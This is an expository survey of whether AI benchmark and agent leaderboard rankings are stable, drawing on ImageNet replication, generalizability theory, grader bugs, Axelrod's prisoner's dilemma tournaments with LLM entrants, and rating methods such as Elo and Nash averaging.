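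Studies of language models without scaffolds suggest that smaller changes can matter too. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) repeatedly assembled sets of 1,000 questions using four different mixes of subjects. The leaderboard could keep its overall shape while individual models changed places and a different model came out best. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) ran something close to the rewording test on seven small open models and eight benchmarks. Rewording raised some models' scores and lowered others' on the same benchmark, and such uneven shifts can alter a ranking.

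### The case for stable rankings

The best-known evidence that rankings are stable comes from image recognition. Researchers had compared object-recognition programs on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for almost a decade, so many suspected that the programs had become fitted to its test images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 photographs by repeating the original procedure. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave labellers the same instructions.

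Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but a model's old accuracy predicted its new one closely:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 percentage points.

A straight line with a positive slope preserves the models' order. The slope is greater than 1, so a one-point lead on the old photographs became, on average, a slightly larger lead on the new ones. If later models had owed their gains to years of tuning on the old test set, those gains should have shrunk on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate photographs, the models almost exactly matched their original accuracy.

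The few changes in rank were mostly between models with similar scores. The model originally ranked first came third on the new set, and the one originally ranked fourth came first, but both scored 72.2%. AlexNet, a much older model, ranked 64th on both sets.

This study found that scores fell but ranks barely changed, although *Beyond Static Leaderboards* cites it as a classic demonstration that ranks fall under a modest shift. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) reached a similar conclusion. It compared public and final results in more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

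These results make it less likely that repeated use of a test set makes its ranking unreliable. They do not show that a ranking would hold after a larger change, because the new photographs were meant to match the old ones as closely as possible. The ImageNet models also ranged in accuracy from 21% to 83%, and gaps that wide are hard to reverse.

The main evidence that agent rankings are stable comes from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, which used existing results from eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. The study used some agents' results to select a subset of each benchmark's tasks, then checked how well the subset predicted other agents' results on all the tasks. In some checks, these other agents used a scaffold that none of the first group had used, and in others they had joined the leaderboard later.

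The predicted and actual rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 to 0.96 in all five types of check. Predictions of the scores themselves were less robust, with R² (the share of the variation in scores that they explained) falling from 0.90 in the easiest check to 0.54 in the hardest. This can happen because a new scaffold may raise every agent's score above the prediction without changing the order.

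These figures use whichever method of selecting tasks worked best for each benchmark. Averaged over all methods, the correlations were 0.85 to 0.91. The overlap between the subset and the full benchmark also raises the correlations, because an agent that passes a subset task by luck improves both of its scores. If all agents were equally skilled and every result were an independent coin toss, scores on a subset of k tasks would still have a correlation of √(k/m) with scores on all m tasks. The study recommends keeping tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, which retained 37% of the tasks overall in the main results. With that share of tasks, luck alone would give a correlation of about 0.61.

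The observed correlations are well above that, so the study supports testing new agents on fewer tasks from the same benchmark. The Exgentic correlations measure whether a ranking on one benchmark predicts the ranking on another, which the study did not test. The two papers therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

### Is there one general ability?

If AI systems differ mainly in a single general ability, their rankings should carry over even between quite different tasks. The research organisation Epoch AI has argued for something close to this. Its *Benchmark correlations* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different ones, so agreement was only modestly lower across subjects.

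Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to look for a few dimensions underlying many benchmark scores. It found one large dimension, which Epoch interprets as general capability, and a much smaller one that was borderline significant. Models high on the smaller dimension, nicknamed "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models, tend to be good at agentic tasks but weak at vision and perhaps mathematics. If this second dimension is real, a general ranking will differ somewhat from a ranking of models as agents.

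A bigger difficulty is the range of models compared. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that including models released years apart raises the correlations, because such models differ on almost any task. If ten new models all beat ten old ones on two benchmarks, but the two benchmarks' rankings within each generation are unrelated, the expected Spearman correlation across all 20 models is 0.75, about the same as Epoch's median. A customer choosing among the ten new models still could not use their ranking on one benchmark to predict their ranking on the other. Epoch's data may be less extreme than this example, but the overall correlation cannot rule out such a pattern.

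Researchers also disagree on how many distinct abilities AI models have. The *ADELE technical blog* cites one earlier study that found a single general factor and another that found three, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* extends Epoch's single scale to four skills, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI models.

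Benchmarks may disagree partly because developers prepare their models for different tests. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) examined this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. When they first tested the models as released, the average Kendall's τ between benchmarks was 0.52, so two benchmarks agreed on the order of about 76% of model pairs on average. Agreement was little better between benchmarks on the same subject, at 0.54 for language understanding and 0.55 for mathematics.

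They then gave every model the same additional training for each benchmark before testing it. Average agreement between benchmarks rose to 0.76, meaning that two benchmarks ranked about 88% of model pairs in the same order on average. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and a single dimension now accounted for 86% of the variance in scores. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar effect on two mathematics benchmarks using a method that needs no training data, so the agreement is less likely to be a product of the particular training material.

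Much of the instability seems to come from unequal preparation, and the models would seem to rank fairly consistently if they were equally prepared. But customers who use a model as released are affected by the unequal preparation, so the lower figure of 0.52 is the relevant one for them. The higher figure is more useful to a company that plans to train a model on its own work. None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters and none ran as an agent, so the size of the effect for today's best agents is unknown.

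### Why more tasks may not settle a ranking

Whether adding tasks makes an unreliable ranking more reliable depends on where the unreliability comes from. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, using 30,859 runs from 22 agent benchmarks, nine of them from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). They used generalizability theory, a method from psychological testing that divides the variation in scores among its sources.

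To rank models on one benchmark, they calculate

reliability = M / (M + T/t + S/s + R/(ts)),

where t is the number of tasks and s the number of scaffolds. M is the variance of the models' underlying abilities. T is the variance that arises because some models do relatively better on some tasks, and S is the same for scaffolds. R is what remains, including chance. A task that is equally hard for every model does not enter the formula, because it doesn't affect the order.

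Adding tasks shrinks only the terms divided by t. With unlimited tasks, reliability approaches M / (M + S/s), which is less than 1 whenever some models suit some scaffolds better than others. With invented values of M = 1, T = 2, S = 1 and R = 3.3, reliability is 0.64 for 50 tasks and two scaffolds. Unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.67, but four scaffolds with the same 50 tasks would raise it to 0.77.

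Results on the real benchmarks were similar. Reliability for ranking models ranged from 0.148 to 0.841 across the nine HAL benchmarks, and unlimited extra tasks would have added at most 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-navigation benchmark that already has 300 tasks, the extra tasks would have raised reliability from 0.148 to 0.153.

Rankings of complete agents, scaffold included, were much more reliable than rankings of models. Their reliabilities were 0.935 to 0.994, because a scaffold's advantage is then part of what the tester wants to measure. A HAL benchmark can therefore be a good guide to how the listed agents would rank on more tasks of the same kind but a poor one for choosing a model to put in a new scaffold. The reliability estimates for models are uncertain, since each HAL benchmark has only two or three scaffolds.

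Rankings based on more benchmarks are more useful to a customer who wants a model for varied work. Hardy and colleagues estimated that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a general ranking from 0.44 to 0.75. Testing about 14 tasks per benchmark would still give a reliability of about 0.71 and would cost roughly $8,100, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set.

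One of the few direct tests of predictive validity compared HAL's rankings of models with those on four other agent benchmarks. Ranking models by their plain average score gave a mean Kendall's τ of 0.46, or agreement on about 73% of pairs. Ranking them by estimates that adjusted for the tasks, scaffolds and benchmarks each model had faced gave 0.79, or about 89%. Three of the four comparisons included only six or seven models. In the largest, with 20 models, the adjustment raised τ from 0.57 to 0.77, but that comparison used SWE-bench Verified, and HAL already includes a small version of that benchmark. The result is encouraging for carefully adjusted rankings and suggests that a plain average loses some of the information in the results.

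### When the grader changes the ranking

A ranking can be highly reliable and still be wrong if the grading software makes the same mistake every time. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found such a mistake in HAL's results for TAU-bench Airline, where agents change flight bookings for simulated customers. HAL ran nine models in both a scaffold designed for this benchmark and a general-purpose one. On the 41 tasks that involve the bookings database, the general-purpose scaffold scored 13 points lower, making it look as if its flexibility hurt performance.

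The benchmark grades a conversation only once it has formally ended. The general-purpose scaffold often sent a closing message and stopped without triggering that ending, so the grader never ran and HAL recorded a failure. Only 51% of its conversations were graded, compared with 98% for the specialised scaffold. When Liu applied the benchmark's own rule to the saved records, without rerunning any agent, the general-purpose scaffold's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, which closed the gap. Among 27 individual runs, 48 of the 351 pairs (about 14%) reversed order.

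Not all of the recovered points reflect skill. Most came from tasks where the agent only has to look something up. The benchmark passes any agent that leaves the database unchanged on these tasks, even if the agent did nothing. On tasks that required changing a booking, accuracy rose only from 28% to 33%.

Correctly fixing a benchmark's grading can also reorder its leaderboard. A fix to the grading of banking tasks in τ²-bench, a successor to TAU-bench, changed the order of 4 of 136 pairs of models and moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. A separate fault in the benchmark's re-grading command misread four files of telecom results and cut their scores by 59 to 82 points without producing an error message.

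These findings make the high reliabilities for complete agents harder to interpret, because Hardy and colleagues also analysed HAL's records of TAU-bench Airline. If a grader consistently fails to score one scaffold's work, the resulting gap looks like a stable difference between agents and would reappear on new tasks under the same grader. The errors were too small to change which generation of models appears stronger, according to Liu, but they did affect the finer comparisons that people consult a leaderboard for.

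HAL's maintainers reproduced the fault and added a warning in October 2026, but the published scores remain unchanged. Liu recommends that leaderboards report the share of runs that the grader scored. An entry showing 30% accuracy with only 51% of runs graded would have alerted readers to the problem.

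## Does the best agent depend on who else is playing?

Even with a fixed task and error-free grading, which of two agents ranks higher can depend on the other agents taking part. The repeated prisoner's dilemma is convenient for studying this because its players can be so simple that basic arithmetic gives every result.

### Axelrod's two tournaments

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, yet two defectors each earn less than two cooperators. When the same players play many rounds, each can reward or punish the other's earlier moves, and no strategy is best against every opponent.

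In 1979, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers who had studied the prisoner's dilemma to submit programs for playing it. Each of the 14 entries played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move, won with the highest total score. It averaged 504 points a match, compared with the 600 each program would have scored if both had cooperated in every round.

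Axelrod (1980), in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, reported a second tournament, whose 62 entrants could study the results of the first. This time the players did not know how long a match would last. Tit-for-tat won again, but its earlier victory had influenced the other entries. Many of them resembled tit-for-tat or cooperated well with it, according to Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*.

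### A population that changes with the results

A round-robin tournament, in which everyone plays everyone, gives each entrant the same weight. In what he called an ecological analysis, Axelrod instead let successful programs become more common from one imaginary generation to the next. Let xᵢ be strategy i's share of the population and V(i; j) its score in a match against strategy j. Its average score is then

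fᵢ = x₁V(i; 1) + x₂V(i; 2) + … + xₙV(i; n),

which is a leaderboard's weighted mean with population shares as the weights. Its share of the next generation is

new xᵢ = xᵢ × fᵢ / f̄,

where f̄ is the mean score of the whole population. This is a version of the replicator rule from evolutionary game theory. Strategies that score above the mean grow and the rest shrink, so the results of each generation set the weights for the next one.

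In this example, three strategies play ten-round matches. The table shows the points that each row's strategy scores against each column's strategy.

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Always defect | 50 | 10 | 14 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 | 30 |

Against the defector, tit-for-tat loses the first round by 5 to 0, and then both defect in the remaining nine rounds. Starting from equal thirds, the population changes as follows.

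| Generation | Cooperator share | Defector share | Tit-for-tat share | Cooperator score | Defector score | Tit-for-tat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 20.00 | 24.67 | 23.00 |
| 2 | 29.6% | 36.5% | 34.0% | 19.06 | 23.18 | 22.34 |
| 3 | 26.0% | 39.0% | 35.0% | 18.31 | 21.80 | 21.81 |
| 4 | 22.8% | 40.7% | 36.6% | 17.80 | 20.57 | 21.46 |
| 5 | 20.0% | 41.3% | 38.7% | 17.62 | 19.55 | 21.33 |
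| 6 | 17.7% | 40.6% | 41.6% | 17.81 | 18.76 | 21.47 |
| 10 | 13.6% | 25.9% | 60.5% | 22.23 | 17.87 | 24.56 |
| 20 | 13.8% | 0.6% | 85.6% | 29.82 | 18.95 | 29.87 |

The defector wins the first round-robin because a third of its opponents are cooperators, and it scores 50 points against each of them. As defectors spread, cooperators become rarer and the defector's score falls. Tit-for-tat overtakes it in the third generation, by less than 0.02 points. If c is the cooperators' share of the population and d is the defectors' share, tit-for-tat's lead over the defector is 16 − 36c − 17d. An increase in the cooperators' share therefore helps the defector against tit-for-tat about twice as much as an equal increase in the defectors' share.

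The three strategies played the same way throughout, so the order changed only because their shares did. A competition's organisers can change the shares by accident if they admit several near-copies of one program. Some rating methods are therefore designed for clone invariance, which means that adding copies of a program doesn't change the ratings.

### Winning, resisting invasion and shaping the population

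A tournament score measures how well a strategy does in one population, not whether it can keep newcomers out once it is common. Where almost everyone plays tit-for-tat, residents score 30 and a rare defector scores 14, so defection cannot spread. In a population of defectors, residents score 10 and a lone tit-for-tat player scores 9, so tit-for-tat cannot spread either. Each strategy resists invasion by the other, even though tit-for-tat residents score three times as much as resident defectors. Tit-for-tat can take over from the defectors only if it starts with more than one seventeenth of the population, about 6%, because its players then meet each other often enough to outscore the defectors.

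A population that resists one invader may not resist another. A program that plays tit-for-tat for nine rounds and defects in the tenth scores 32 against tit-for-tat, more than the 30 that residents score against each other. The program must know when the match will end to do this, and programs in the second tournament did not have that information.

Strategies also affect which others survive. If the example had only cooperators and defectors, the cooperators would die out and everyone left would score 10. With tit-for-tat present, the defectors die out, cooperators remain at about 14% of the population, and nearly everyone scores 30. Tit-for-tat has this effect even though it never outscores an opponent in a match. Once the defectors are gone, cooperators score the same as tit-for-tat, so in a finite population their share can drift upwards by chance. If that share passed four ninths, a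 few new defectors would outscore both strategies and could spread again.

### How robust was tit-for-tat's victory?

*Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reanalysed the scores of Axelrod's first tournament. The top eight programs were all "nice", meaning they never defected first. They scored almost the same against one another, so their order depended on their scores against the other programs, especially two that Axelrod called "kingmakers". Against one of these, Graaskamp, tit-for-tat scored 597 and the runner-up, T&C, scored 310. This one entrant decided who won, because removing Graaskamp from the published score table puts T&C first with an average of 514, ahead of tit-for-tat's 498.

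Rapoport and colleagues also changed the format by dividing the 15 programs into three groups of five and sending each group's winner to a final. Across all 756,756 ways of forming the groups, tit-for-tat won 11% of the tournaments and T&C won 30%. Tit-for-tat reached the final more often than any other program, but it usually faced other nice programs there. In matches among themselves, the eight nice programs totalled between 4,789 and 4,794 points, so the winning margin in these finals was often about a tenth of one per cent. This shows that tit-for-tat's victory depended on the format, but such small margins are poor evidence that T&C plays better.

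Tit-for-tat won no matches, so it would have finished last if the tournament had been decided by matches won. This objection is weaker because Axelrod had told entrants to maximise their points, and a program built to win matches would have played differently. The winner also depends on the payoffs. Rapoport and colleagues cite simulations by Kretz in which different strategies won under different payoffs, even though the game was always a prisoner's dilemma.

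The second tournament's results have held up better. Knight and colleagues restored the original Fortran code of its programs and ran the tournament 25,000 times to average out the random moves some of them make. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs, and a program by Otto Borufsen, originally third, won 31%. The original runner-up came only twelfth, possibly because of a bug in the surviving code, which the researchers corrected.

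They then added programs from a modern library of 209. Tit-for-tat won 85% of the tournaments with one extra entrant, 72% with two, 61% with three and 75% with four. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the earlier 63%, because each enlarged tournament used results from 250 repetitions, which removes much of the luck. But they suggest that tit-for-tat would usually still have won with a few newcomers added, as long as the original entrants made up most of the competition.

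Tit-for-tat did lose first place when the entrants changed more. When all 272 programs played, the best of the original ones was Borufsen's, in 16th place. Most of those above it had been trained by automated search, rather than having their rules written by hand. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes an earlier tournament with 176 strategies, in which tit-for-tat also failed to win any of the 50,000 repetitions.

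Noise, a small chance that a player's move is flipped, also hurts tit-for-tat. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, and they then take turns defecting. Each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3 until another accident changes the pattern. With 1% noise among the original programs, Borufsen's fell to tenth but still finished ahead of tit-for-tat. Borufsen's program can break out of repeated retaliation, an ability that was of little use in the original, mostly cooperative competition. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair, since many entrants would have prepared for noise if the rules had included it.

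### Evolutionary tournaments with language models

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) put language models into populations with ten classic strategies, including tit-for-tat. Before each move, the model received the history of the match and the chance that it would end after that round, and wrote a short justification for its choice. Most of the tournaments began with two copies each of 12 players and lasted five phases. After each phase, the researchers multiplied a strategy's number of copies by the square of its score relative to the average strategy and rounded to whole players, keeping the total at 24. Squaring makes selection harsher than under Axelrod's rule.

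The main variable was p, the chance that a match ends after each round. Matches last 1/p rounds on average, so two tit-for-tat players average 3/p points each. A constant defector facing tit-for-tat gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average of 4 + 1/p. In theory, tit-for-tat can therefore keep defectors out only if p is below one half. The table shows the final number of copies in the four tournaments with the newer pair of models.

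| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 3 | Bayesian, 7 |
| 10%, with a random player added each phase | 3 | 2 | Bayesian and Generous Tit-for-Tat, 4 each |
| 25% | 2 | 2 | All 12 level at 2 |
| 75% | 16 | 0 | Gemini, 16 |

(Bayesian is a program that estimates which strategy its opponent is using and plays the best reply. Generous Tit-for-Tat forgives one defection in ten.)

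At 75%, Gemini cooperated in only 2% of its moves and took over two thirds of the population, while GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96% and died out. Payne and Alloui-Cros credit Gemini with strategic adaptation, and it did cooperate far more when matches were longer. But its victory also depended on which other strategies had entered. Always defecting suits such short matches, and none of the ten classic strategies did so, which left Gemini without a direct rival. A one-line program that always defects would probably have done about as well.

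Rounding is a simpler explanation for the unchanged population at 25% than the balance between cooperation and exploitation that the researchers propose. A strategy with two copies stays at two if its score is between about 87% and 112% of the average, so moderate differences in performance don't change the number of copies. The difference between two and three copies at 10% is also hard to interpret, because the researchers ran each tournament only once. The result at 75% is much larger, but it also comes from a single run.

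In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had models write complete strategies in advance instead of choosing each move. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote 25 strategies per style of prompt for each of three attitudes (aggressive, cooperative and neutral), and the researchers turned these strategies into code. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds. The population had 12 players, who each kept a fixed attitude and used a randomly drawn strategy of that attitude for every match.

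They used a Moran process, in which chance plays a larger part than in the replicator rule. After everyone has played everyone, the process copies one player, chosen with probability proportional to its points, and the copy replaces a player chosen at random. This repeats until only one attitude is left. If no attitude had an advantage, each would win a share of runs equal to its starting share of players. With GPT-4o's strategies from the plainest prompt, aggression won 14% of 100 runs from an equal start, well below its starting share of 33%. When eight of the 12 players started out aggressive, it won 66% of runs, almost exactly its starting share.

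The payoffs help explain the difference. Aggressive players averaged 1.81 points a round against each other, while cooperative players averaged 1.55 against aggressive ones. Aggression could therefore resist invasion by a few cooperators, even though two cooperative players earned 3.00 each when they met. With eight aggressive players and two players of each of the other attitudes, the published payoffs give every attitude an average of 1.94 points, so chance largely decided how the population evolved. Claude's aggressive strategies were less effective and won only 36% of the runs from the same starting mix.

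*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models and 500 runs per condition. The table gives the share of runs that aggression won with the plainest prompt. Noise means a 10% chance that a move flips.

| Model | Equal start | Equal start, noise | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
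| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| Expected with no advantage | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

Conditions often mattered more than the differences between providers that Zúñiga Bolívar emphasises. With an aggressive majority, adding noise raised the share of aggressive strategies by 27 to 48 percentage points, while the widest gap between models under the same conditions was 24 points. The differences between models could also come from either the strategies or the coding, because each provider's own model turned its strategies into code. The 500 runs reduce the effect of chance in the evolutionary process, but they all reuse the same 75 strategies per model and prompt, so a new set might behave differently.

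Both experiments kept each model's strategies in a separate population, so they do not show how one company's agents would fare among another's. That would require tests with unfamiliar co-players. It is also unclear whether the cooperative tendency would persist in larger groups. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied much larger populations in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* and, according to Zúñiga Bolívar's summary, found that newer models made collective outcomes worse. They also used a different selection process, based on cultural evolution, so either population size or the selection process could explain the disagreement.

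## Can one rating sum up an agent?

Most competitions reduce an agent's results to a single number, even though those results depend on who else has entered. One number works well when agents can be ranked so that each beats everyone below it, but less well when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. An agent's rating can also change just because somebody enters a second copy of an existing agent.

### What a rating predicts

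In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that agent i beats agent j depends only on the difference between their ratings. On the scale familiar from chess, it is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400)).

A lead of 100 points predicts a 64% chance of winning, 200 points 76% and 400 points 91%. The Elo system, which Arpad Elo designed for chess, estimates these ratings one match at a time:

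new rᵢ = rᵢ + K × (result − predicted chance of winning),

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is typically 16 or 32. With K = 32, a player with a 100-point lead gains about 12 points by winning and loses about 20 by losing.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that if every pair of agents plays equally often, the ratings settle where each agent's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Very different results can therefore produce the same ratings. Rock, paper and scissors each beat one opponent and lose to the other, so all three receive the same rating. The formula then gives each a 50% chance of winning any match between them, although each pairing always has the same winner.

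### The ladder and the cycle

Balduzzi and colleagues separate what a rating captures from what it discards. They first convert each win probability p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which are 0 for an even match, 1 for a 73% chance of winning and 2 for 88%. If Aᵢⱼ is the log-odds of i beating j, an agent's rating is its average over all n agents, counting a match against itself as 0:

rᵢ = (Aᵢ₁ + Aᵢ₂ + … + Aᵢₙ) / n.

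Each result then splits into two parts:

Aᵢⱼ = (rᵢ − rⱼ) + cᵢⱼ.

The bracket is the transitive part, or ladder, and cᵢⱼ is the cyclic part. (One unit of log-odds is about 174 Elo points. Elo ratings are essentially these averages, though they can differ somewhat.) The table splits an example, made by adding a ladder and a cycle from the paper, into these two parts.

| Pairing | Log-odds | Win rate | Ladder part | Cyclic part |
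|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 2 | 88% | 1 | 1 |
| B against C | 2 | 88% | 1 | 1 |
| A against C | 1 | 73% | 2 | −1 |

The ratings are 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C. They rank the agents correctly but wrongly predict that A will beat C more often than it beats B. The cyclic part works like rock-paper-scissors, giving A an edge over B, B over C and C over A. Here the rating gap between A and C outweighs C's edge, so A still beats C overall and the ranking doesn't show the cycle. A single rating per agent reproduces all the win rates only if the log-odds around every trio sum to zero (Aᵢⱼ + Aⱼₖ + Aₖᵢ = 0). In this example they sum to 3.

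Statisticians still use this split. For example, *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) adds a cyclic part to the Bradley-Terry model and examines how much of that part the competitors' known features can explain.

When the cyclic part is large, a rating can predict the wrong winner. Balduzzi and colleagues fitted Elo ratings to published results for eight Go programs, Zen and seven versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo. They then looked closely at Zen and two AlphaGo versions, one with a value network, which judges positions, and the other with a policy network, which suggests moves. The table gives the first-named program's chance of winning.

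| Pairing | Actual | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picks the wrong winner in two of the three pairings. The last column comes from an extension that gives each program two more numbers, u and v, and adds uᵢvⱼ − vᵢuⱼ to the difference in ratings. This term can represent a cycle, and it corrects both mistakes. Some improvement is unsurprising, because the extension uses three numbers per program instead of one. The extra numbers help predict matches but not rank the programs, because no ranking of three programs in a cycle can agree with all their results.

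### Copies change the ranking

Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time, which is log-odds of about 4.6. Each agent's average log-odds is 0. Balduzzi and colleagues then add an exact copy of C. A now beats one opponent and loses to two, so its average across the four agents falls to (4.6 − 4.6 − 4.6)/4 = −1.15. B's rises to +1.15 because it beats both copies. B now looks like the best agent, although no agent has changed how it plays.

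Elo ratings change in the same way. With win rates of 90% instead of 99%, Balduzzi and colleagues report that adding a second C raises B's rating from 0 to 63 and lowers A's from 0 to −63. That 126-point gap implies that B will beat A about two times in three, but B wins one match in ten. Inexact copies can also distort the ratings. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), Lanctot, Larson and colleagues count any agents that perform similarly as clones, and they find that Elo's prediction errors can rise very quickly as clones enter. Several releases of one company's model could have this effect without anyone intending it.

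Copied tasks cause the same problem on a benchmark. In another example from Balduzzi and colleagues, three agents attempt three tasks, and the benchmark's designers then add a slight variation of the third task.

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Variation of task 3 | Mean of three | Mean of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 77 | 86 | 83.75 |
| B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 85 | 84.75 |
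| C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 98 | 84 | 87.5 |

The extra task reverses the entire ranking, although it provides almost no new information about the agents. Adding copies of agents or tasks can change the ratings, so neither Elo nor a plain average is clone-invariant.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging, a clone-invariant alternative. It replaces the equal weights of a plain average with weights from an imaginary contest, or meta-game, between two people who know the full table of results. Each secretly chooses a team by setting the probability of fielding each agent. The payoff is the expected log-odds of one team's agent beating the other's.

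The next step is to find a Nash equilibrium, a pair of teams where neither person could gain by switching to a different one. In the three-way cycle, anyone who fields A more than a third of the time gives the opponent a reason to field C. Only a team that uses each agent a third of the time avoids this. If one agent beats all the others, both people field that agent every time.

With two copies of C, the game has many equilibria, because the copies can split C's probability of 1/3 in any proportion. Nash averaging uses the equilibrium with the highest entropy, which spreads the probabilities most evenly. The weights become 1/3 for A, 1/3 for B and 1/6 for each copy of C.

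An agent's score is its average log-odds against this equilibrium team. For A, that is

(1/3 × 4.6) + (1/6 × −4.6) + (1/6 × −4.6) = 0.

B and both copies of C also score 0, so all the agents tie, just as they did before anyone copied C.

Nash averaging can give less intuitive results outside a pure cycle. In the earlier example of a ladder with a hidden cycle, A beats both others, so it receives all the weight. B and C then score −2 and −1, their log-odds against A. This places C second, even though B beats C 88% of the time. That order makes sense for someone who expects to face only the best agent, but not for someone who will meet all three.

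### Humans and Atari games in 2018

In the meta-game for a benchmark, one person chooses agents to maximize the score, and the other chooses tasks to minimize it. Balduzzi and colleagues applied this to published scores on 54 Atari video games. Their 20 "agents" included human players, a program that pressed buttons at random and one that did nothing. They rescaled each game's scores to run from 0 to 1.

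Under Nash averaging, the human players tied for first place with the best agents of the time. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that agents had not yet surpassed humans overall and only appeared to have because the collection contained too many games that suited agents. That conclusion is now out of date, since the agent Agent57 outperformed the Atari human benchmark in 2020.

The tie was also less informative than it sounds, because every agent with positive weight in the equilibrium has the same score. Suppose a program scores 1 on nine similar games and 0 on a tenth, while a human scores 0.5 on the nine and 1 on the tenth. Their plain averages are 0.90 and 0.55. In the equilibrium, the tenth game has a weight of one third and the other nine share two thirds, so both players score 0.67, even though the human is better at only one game. That may be fair if the nine games test only one skill,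 but the plain average is a better guide for a user who plays all ten equally often.

Rescaling the scores also affects the outcome, because the equilibrium depends on how far apart the agents' scores are. *Nash without Numbers* (2026) revisits agent evaluation on Atari games with a method that needs only the order of the scores. The method gives each agent one of four grades on each game, based on which quarter of the ranking it falls in.

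### What developers learn to improve

If developers try to raise a rating, its weights affect which abilities they work on. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* because nobody can rerun the development of real language models under different rating systems.

The simulation represents a model as a list of ability levels in several independent skills, and a prompt as a mix of those skills. A model's advantage over another on a prompt is the difference between their abilities, weighted by the prompt's mix. Each round adds a new model, built from random improvements to receive the highest rating. The prompts stay fixed in one version of the simulation, while in another each round also adds the best of 64 candidate prompts. When Elo determines the ratings, the best prompt is the one that separates existing models most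 widely, a criterion that designers of real benchmarks also use.

Over 32 trials, models that maximised Elo increasingly specialised in whichever skills the initial prompts over-represented. They did so because improving a skill raises a model's average advantage in proportion to that skill's share of the prompts. If the average prompt is 50% skill one, 30% skill two and 20% skill three, a unit of improvement in skill one raises the average advantage by 0.5, and a unit in skill three raises it by only 0.2. Adding prompts that separated the models made the specialisation worse, because once models differ mostly in one skill, the prompts that best separate them also test that skill.

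The simulation assumes that further progress in a skill never becomes harder and that developers care only about the rating. Specialisation follows almost directly from these assumptions. The simulation is therefore good evidence that an incentive to specialise exists, but it provides little evidence of how strong that incentive is in practice. The incentive is harmful only if a skill is more common in the prompts than in actual use.

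### Ratings from three-player games

Liu and colleagues found that models kept developing a range of skills when the simulation used equilibrium ratings instead. These ratings come from a game in which one player chooses a prompt and two others, the "king" and the "rebel", each choose a model to answer it. The king scores between −1 and +1 depending on which answer a judge prefers, and the rebel normally gets the negative of that score. The prompt player receives the size of the difference, which rewards prompts that separate the two models. The rebel scores −1 if it chooses the same model as the king, which prevents the two from settling on one model and leaving nothing to compare.

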